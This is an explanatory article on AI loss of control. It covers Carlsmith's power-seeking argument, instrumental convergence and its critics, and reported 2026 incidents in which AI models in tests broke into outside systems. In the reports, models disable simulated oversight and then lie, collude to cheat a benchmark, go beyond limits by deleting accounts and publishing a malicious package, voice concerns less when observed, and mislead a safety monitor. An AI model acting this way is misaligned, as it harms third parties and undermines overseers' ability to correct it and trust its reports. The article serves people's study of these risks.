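# How artificial general intelligence could take control of truth and human decisions, and the arguments about loss of control

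## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people, or large groups of experts, at nearly everything. Some researchers who study such systems think people could lose control of them, perhaps permanently. Part of their worry is that an AI system could gain or keep power over people by shaping what they believe and decide.

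The claim has two steps. The first is that a very capable AI system might come to operate outside human control, and that people might then be unable to regain control. The second is that control over what people believe could be both a means to that outcome and a result of it. A system might escape control by misleading its supervisors or talking someone into giving it more access. If it already held decisive power, or if most people had come to rely on it for their facts, its output would largely determine what they believed. Each step needs its own evidence, because a system might take control through cyberattacks without persuading anyone, and a very persuasive system might stay firmly under the control of the company that owns it.

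Control depends partly on what people believe, because they need to know that something is wrong with a machine before they can correct it. An operator has to find out what the system is doing, recognise the fault, and then change or stop the system, often after convincing colleagues or a government to agree. False beliefs can prevent any of these steps. If the system gives a misleading account of its actions, people may not notice the fault. Those who do notice may trust the system's judgment over their own and explain the fault away. Others may recognise the fault but still fail to act because they cannot convince enough people that it exists.

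There is some evidence for the first two of these failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. Given that instruction, the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. The review also covers a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Even without any deception, participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI.

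The worry is about as old as computing, and Bengio and colleagues name Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good among those who raised it. Turing, who laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, suggested in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 about machines that people cannot effectively interrupt once started. He argued that anyone who builds one needs to be sure its purpose is the one they actually want. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine that could beat people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". People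 would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine would tell them how to keep it under control. That condition raises the problem of truth, because the machine's answer would help only if it was honest or if people could tell when it was not.

### Loss of control and its three conditions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. "General-purpose" means able to do a wide variety of tasks, so the definition does not require AGI. The definition excludes ordinary misbehaviour. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. No one had intended this, but the developer could still change the chatbot or switch it off.

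The definition covers an active form, in which the AI system itself undermines human control, and a passive form, in which people give up control by relying on AI for decisions and other important functions. A takeover is an active loss of control that leaves AI systems with decisive power over humanity. Bengio and colleagues analyze the active form and name three conditions that would all have to hold for it to happen.

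The first condition is capability. Experts do not agree on which abilities a system would need, or how much of each. Three of the seven abilities on the review's partial list concern human minds: deception (systematically producing false beliefs in others), theory of mind (inferring and predicting what people believe and want) and persuasion. The other four are acting autonomously on long plans, using information about its own situation (for example, that it is under test), evading monitoring, and making copies of itself that keep running. Persuasion here means changing beliefs or actions by communication, including sound argument. Manipulation changes them by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The difference matters because a system that changed many minds by giving good reasons would leave people as able to correct it as before.

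In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that researchers had seen these abilities only in rudimentary form, mostly in laboratories, and that no system could combine them over long periods in the real world. That judgment soon became dated. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

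Besides capability, loss of control requires a second condition, a propensity to use that capability against human control. A system might have this propensity because someone instructs it to undermine control, out of malice or because they think AI should be free of human restrictions. The more common concern is that the system is misaligned, meaning it tends to act in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment describes behaviour, and a misaligned system need not be malicious or conscious.

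Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce misalignment. One is goal misspecification, where developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. These failures are harmless in themselves, and none of the systems sought power. To argue that such failures could lead to a struggle for control, people need a further claim, usually that money, access and staying switched on help with almost any goal.

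The third condition is a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform), what resources and channels the system can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot cannot set up new computing resources for itself, but an agent with access to cloud infrastructure might be able to.

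People decide all of this, and people can be persuaded, so this condition may be harder to manage than it first appears. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise those who deploy AI to allow for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access and wider permissions. If so, the conditions are not independent, since a system with enough of the first could use it to gain the third.

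Experts disagree widely about how likely all this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others consider catastrophic outcomes implausible because they think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about the same three questions: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

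### What the law means by it

Two recent legal texts use "loss of control" more broadly, mainly because neither requires the loss to be irreversible. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of six features that contribute to making a risk "systemic", but does not require it. The State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not define loss of control, but it requires developers of the largest models to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. Developers would have to report a model that escaped their control for an afternoon and caused a death, even if it was then easy to shut down and so fell outside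 the international definition. A model that nobody could ever shut down would meet the international definition, but if it had so far hurt no one, it would not count as a loss of control that California requires developers to report.

The EU code also lists "harmful manipulation", the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, as a risk separate from loss of control. A company that has to run tests has good reason to keep the two risks apart. The claim about truth involves both, because a system may get out of control by manipulating a decision-maker. The code partly allows for this by naming deception as a possible source of loss of control.

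Stix and colleagues compared many such definitions, found no consensus, and proposed degrees of loss of control instead, ranked by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is a contained nuisance, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still halt with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They exclude human disempowerment (humanity's loss of the ability to influence outcomes) because they consider it too uncertain. This leaves out a case that matters a good deal to the claim about truth, in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control.

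### Existential risk without extinction

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition therefore also covers outcomes that humanity survives. Bostrom's examples of these include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it, and a repressive world government, perhaps formed by a small group in control of the first superintelligence.

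Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later sorted such outcomes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realization" and subsequent ruin. In a flawed realization, humanity develops its technology about as far as it can go, but achieves only a small part of the value that was possible and cannot feasibly correct this.

Bostrom puts this on a level with extinction because of the size of the future at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Permanently and drastically lowering the quality of those lives would destroy about as much value as preventing them. The calculation assumes that value adds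 up across lives and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. Bostrom calls this a simplified case and argues that people who reject it have other reasons to avoid such a catastrophe, for instance if they see the human future as a project shared across generations.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar position. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation remains but has little or no value. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from the book in Nautilus,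 Ord points out that humanity can currently choose its own future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot. A species that cannot choose its future can still survive for a long time, at the discretion of a more capable one.

On both accounts, a permanent loss of control can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Bostrom, however, uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines, so a future that went very well without people in control would not count as one. For him, loss of control is existential when the outcome is bad and irreversible. Very few of the events that California or the EU would class as a loss of control come close to meeting that standard.

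### Two places for truth

One way researchers who work on existential risk bring truth into the argument is by treating control over what people believe as a tool for taking and keeping power. Deception and persuasion can weaken oversight before a takeover and could protect the takeover afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains an early version of the second idea, in which a misguided world government protects itself from revolt with advanced surveillance or "mind-control technologies". The ruler in that example is human, but an AI system in the same position would benefit from such methods in the same way, because people who never come to believe that something is wrong have no reason to resist.

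Truth also matters because sound collective judgment depends on it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring. A society has to work out what is happening before it can respond to a pandemic, an arms race or a misaligned AI, so damage to its ability to reason together makes every other risk worse. This damage could occur without any AI intending it, through propaganda that people order from obedient systems, flattering chatbots, or more plausible text than anyone has time to check.

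Bostrom had given a longer-term reason for the same concern. People may be badly confused about what is ultimately worth having, and if so, it is very important to preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish and the genie granted it exactly, the result could be an existential catastrophe, because people with full control over their future could still misjudge which one was best.

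Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. The first requires an AI system, or its owner, to be both able and inclined to mislead people on a large scale. The second does not require an adversary, which makes it easier to believe. But societies have always made decisions amid a great deal of error and propaganda, and most of them recovered from their mistakes. To support a claim about existential risk, the second argument needs evidence that AI could make collective judgment much worse than it has been historically and keep it that way, even though AI might also help people check claims and foresee consequences better than they do now.

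## Carlsmith's argument that capable AI systems would seek power

An AI system would need a reason to mislead people on a large scale. The usual suggestion is that doing so would gain it power, which helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) developed this idea into an argument with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and assigned a probability to each. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and chose 2070 as the cut-off because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then to see whether he was right.

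The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They model the world accurately enough to predict what they could do with power over people. A system could have all three properties without being AGI, because it would have to excel at only some of these tasks.

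### The six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the product up to that point.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
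| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first figure from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for in the report. He expects strong incentives because many of the tasks people want AI to do seem to require planning and an understanding of the world. He leaves the remaining 20% mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do those tasks just as well.

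Carlsmith's premise about alignment is that it will be much harder to build a system that does not seek power in the circumstances it actually meets than to build one that merely looks good enough to use. He gives this a 40% chance. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but people don't need one that reliable. They have some control over the circumstances a system meets, and training hard against any power-seeking they observe might help a lot.

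False beliefs are an important reason developers might deploy a dangerous system. The system might pretend to be better aligned than it is, although Carlsmith calls this "a fairly specific behavior" and expects developers to look out for it. Developers might also overestimate how well they can predict and control the system. Or they might know about the danger and go ahead anyway because their competitors will.

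Carlsmith thinks that if the earlier premises hold, such systems are more likely than not to cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He reasons that the least careful developers would start using them and put pressure on the rest. He gives a 35% chance that this doesn't happen, because smaller failures give enough warning, the systems' abilities limit the damage, or people avoid such an expensive mistake.

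Much more would have to happen before humanity was disempowered. A system would need money, computing power, and people or machines to act for it, while others tried to stop it, perhaps with the help of better-behaved AI. Carlsmith lists many ways to get these things. Some involve persuasion, such as recruiting workers through deception or ideological appeals, manipulating political debate, and spreading confusion and mistrust so that institutions respond badly. Others include hacking and selling useful services. Humanity could be disempowered without any single system taking control, just as chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them even though no single human rules them.

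For the last premise, Carlsmith uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. He does not assume that people should keep power over AI forever, and thinks that sharing it might turn out to be right. He objects to systems that force people to share power before they understand the choice.

### How the total moves

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, for instance if someone built such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022, he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%.

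The total is the product of the six premises' probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. Raising the alignment premise from 40% to 80% would bring the total to about 10%, and lowering it to 10% would bring the total to 1.3%. Someone who thinks the AI agents now on sale show that the first two premises are true can set both to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. To reach 40%, the six premises have to average about 86%.

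Splitting an argument into many premises can also bias the result downward. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too little probability. Anyone reluctant to go above 90% will also get a lower total with each added premise, since six premises at 90% give only 53%. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking about the original six. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter used the six premises with different numbers and got about 4%. Carlsmith adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

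### Why power would help with almost any goal

The idea behind Carlsmith's argument is older than his report. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would try to improve itself, stop others from changing its goals, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources, unless people explicitly counteracted these tendencies. An AI would not need a survival instinct or a love of money to behave this way. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being destroyed because it could not then bring the coffee.

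Bostrom developed this into two claims in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so people cannot assume that a very intelligent system would want what they want. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that some goals are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. If both are right, people could predict something about how a superintelligence would behave without knowing its final goal.

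This is why Carlsmith thinks losing control of such systems would differ from other industrial accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. In a summary of a shorter version of the report, Carlsmith compares developing advanced AI to building "a second advanced species", possibly much more powerful than humans.

### How a system could get the wrong goal

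Seeking resources does no harm in itself if the system's final goals are good and it lets people correct it. Carlsmith therefore also needs to explain why developers might fail to give it such goals.

Developers might reward the wrong thing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This changed the observations that determined its reward without changing the tomatoes.

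An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained it on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Getting the coin and reaching the end therefore earned the same reward, so the training did not favor either goal. This is why the agent generally still ran to the end after the researchers moved the coin. They separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck, because those were failures of skill and they were interested in runs where it played well but pursued the wrong goal.

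A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that the coin mattered little. An agent with the standard training got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only be because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Researchers have found remedies for this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes their own version of the experiment, in which they placed the training coins at random in the last fifth of the level and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In another method, described in the 2023 paper, the agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, and it turned back for the coin. But in both cases the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse. With a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work, they would have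 to think of the dangerous alternative goals in advance, or notice them later in a system that might have reasons to hide them.

### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads permanently to outcome A. If the agent stays on, it can choose outcome B, C or D and remain there. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so let each outcome have a value drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best. Shutting down is best only when A is the best outcome, so staying on is best three times in four.

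The result holds for any four different values. If they are 10, 7, 4 and 1, for example, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. A gets the 10 in 6 of these, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use the same method to establish what holds for "most" goals. They take any goal and count the ways of rearranging its values. They prove that, in environments with a suitable structure, if the outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. The three-in-four figure is specific to the example with four outcomes, and with 99 outcomes for staying on it would be 99 in 100.

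They also define power, as the value an agent could get from its position, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's position, V\* is the most reward it could collect from s onward, R(s) is the reward for being at s now, and E is the average over possible goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, an agent that has shut down gets the value of A, which averages 0.5, while an agent that has stayed on gets the highest of three random values, which averages 0.75. The agent that stayed on therefore has more power in this sense.

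Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man. Moving into a ghost leads straight to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the usual score. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the same tendency would lead an intelligent agent in the real world to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their proof covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world. They acknowledge that trained systems rarely act optimally in complex environments, even when they outperform people, and that developers try to choose good goals.

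### Whether trained systems have random goals

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that a count of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals a trained system will have. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have been one. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most rearrangements of these values would favour some crime, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit it. Likewise, the large number of harmful things an AI system could do does not show that its training would lead it to want one of them.

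Counting outcomes can also lead to an odd conclusion. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example above, if Dreamland had 100 outcomes and staying on still had three, an agent with random values would choose Dreamland 100 times in 103. If that is a good prediction, developers could easily make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to its behaviour.

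Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had already tried to extend the theory to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such agents tend to avoid shutdown in new situations. Their proof still relies on counting, since it swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to, so some of the same doubts apply to it.

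The coin experiment suggests a better reply. The agent's goal was far from random, since pursuing it earned high rewards throughout training. But other goals would have earned high rewards too, and the researchers did not decide which one the agent learned. The same might be true of a system that had rarely faced a real shutdown in training. The argument would then require its goals to be unpredictable only where training did not determine them.

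Thorstad agrees that goals can misgeneralise to some degree but expects this to become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations, much as it does in people. Many of the known examples involve very simple agents, and none shows anything close to a desire to disempower humanity. Language models also understand instructions far better than the tomato agent did. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone on Earth tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would consider this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

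The answer is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power, because a system that had only learned which answers people approve of would have given the same answer. Carlsmith raises this problem about honesty, warning that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they would detect.

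### How much power, and at what cost

Power could be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help with many of Gallow's goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because of other things Thorstad cares about. To threaten humanity, a system would have to value power so much, or people so little, that it would accept permanently disempowering them. A slightly wrong goal is not enough for this. For example, a system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

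Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. In a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either one. When there are more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources. For example, an agent that wanted to calculate the digits of pi might prefer to start calculating right away rather than first turn humanity into computers.

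Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

Gallow's results are consistent with the three-in-four example. A is better than B half the time, and the same is true when A is compared with C alone or D alone. Staying on does better overall because it lets the agent choose among B, C and D later, which is the bias towards keeping choices open. The disagreement is over whether taking power from people would keep choices open. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that it might remove some choices, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

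In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea against both critics. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even run some risk to get it.

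Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and in those cases the prediction may fail. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first option, which raises its chance of a good outcome from 5/6 to certainty. An agent that wants only one of the four should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, nobody can say which option it is more likely to choose, or which gives it more power.

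Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever it wanted. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a good chance at such power than of systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and takes effort and resources. Carlsmith does not assume that one system would get far ahead of the rest, so Tarsney's results support his version of the argument less than they would support one with a single dominant system.

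These results also assume that the agent is ideally rational, which trained systems are not. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. The objection matters less for Carlsmith, who avoids treating AI systems as perfect maximisers. An agent can seek power effectively without being a perfect maximiser, as some people do.

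### Which premises are in dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a much stronger claim. It writes in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This claim assumes that someone builds the system, so it doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives. It also predicts extinction, which is a narrower outcome than disempowerment.

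If it is feasible to build advanced AI systems and there are strong incentives to do so, Carlsmith's original figures give a 9.9% probability of existential catastrophe. This rises to 56% if just two of his estimates go from 40% to 95%, the probability that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, and the probability that AI power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity. These changes are close to the points MIRI stresses, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal.

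MIRI's researchers expect AI to quickly go far beyond human abilities. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days could beat any human player. They also note that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. People would have little hope of correcting a system that had such an advantage in everything. But Go has fixed rules and a program can play it millions of times, while a system trying to take over the world might have to wait for laboratory experiments, factories and human cooperation. Carlsmith counts such delays among the reasons a system that seeks power might not get it.

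The critics focus on earlier steps in the argument. Thorstad doubts both that alignment will be so difficult and that misaligned systems would seek power on a dangerous scale. Gallow sets aside the difficulty of alignment and disputes the inference from unknown desires to power-seeking. Tarsney accepts a limited form of that inference and leaves open how hard alignment will be. Others reject the first premise because they think such systems are not feasible, or the last because they think a future without people in control need not be a catastrophe.

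Carlsmith expected some of the evidence on these questions to come from "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or get access they should not have. AI models have since broken into outside systems during tests. Carlsmith also expected more capable systems to produce fewer such incidents whether or not they were better aligned, because they could better predict which behaviour people would notice and correct. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

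## The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests

Several warning shots of the kind Carlsmith described came in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and had used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also broken into outside systems. Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Google had known since late July. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times,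 2026) reports that the company did not think the break-ins required public disclosure.

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. It released its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on July 30, 2026. In September, it added a fourth incident and judged its models much more harshly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

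### What the Claude models did

The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

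| Model | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
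| Internal research model | Entered a real company's system after its own target had shut down | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |

The known harm was small, partly through luck. The most serious data loss that Anthropic reported in July was several hundred rows from one company's database. Anyone could have installed the malicious package, but Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely examine new software. The public repository's defences removed the package within an hour. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

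The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic itself did not find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August. Only one of the seven runs ended because the model recognised that its target was real and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

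### Why Anthropic changed its judgment

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything around them was part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It now describes two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete the task even when doing so could cause harm.

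The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each response it had received from the systems around it, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so during the task.

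Anthropic found that in all four cases the models did not hide evidence of their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command to quit did not work.

One result is harder to reconcile with this. Anthropic paused the record of Mythos 5's run at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the model's operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model held back concerns when communicating with people. Some measurements of the model's internal activity also suggested doubts that it did not write down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive because its tools can produce false explanations.

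A model's false account of its actions can weaken oversight even if nobody intends it to. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's investigators had accepted much the same explanation in July. They corrected themselves within weeks, but only after running experiments that did not rely on the model's explanation.

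### Human error or a disposition

Many observers mainly blamed people. Kerns thinks the details of the Gemini case point to human error, and a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular was involved in incidents at all four companies, which makes a shared fault in the testing more plausible. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and his *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* says that neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's would have hacked anyone without prompting. Anthropic agrees that properly isolated environments would have prevented its incidents.

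Two cases do not fit this reading well. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so nobody had left access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

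A configuration error can explain how a model reached the internet, but not what it did there. Putting different models in the same situation can show how much the behavior depends on the model. Anthropic did this with a simulated exercise that the models could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for another newer model, Opus 5. Since the set-up was the same, much of the difference must come from the models.

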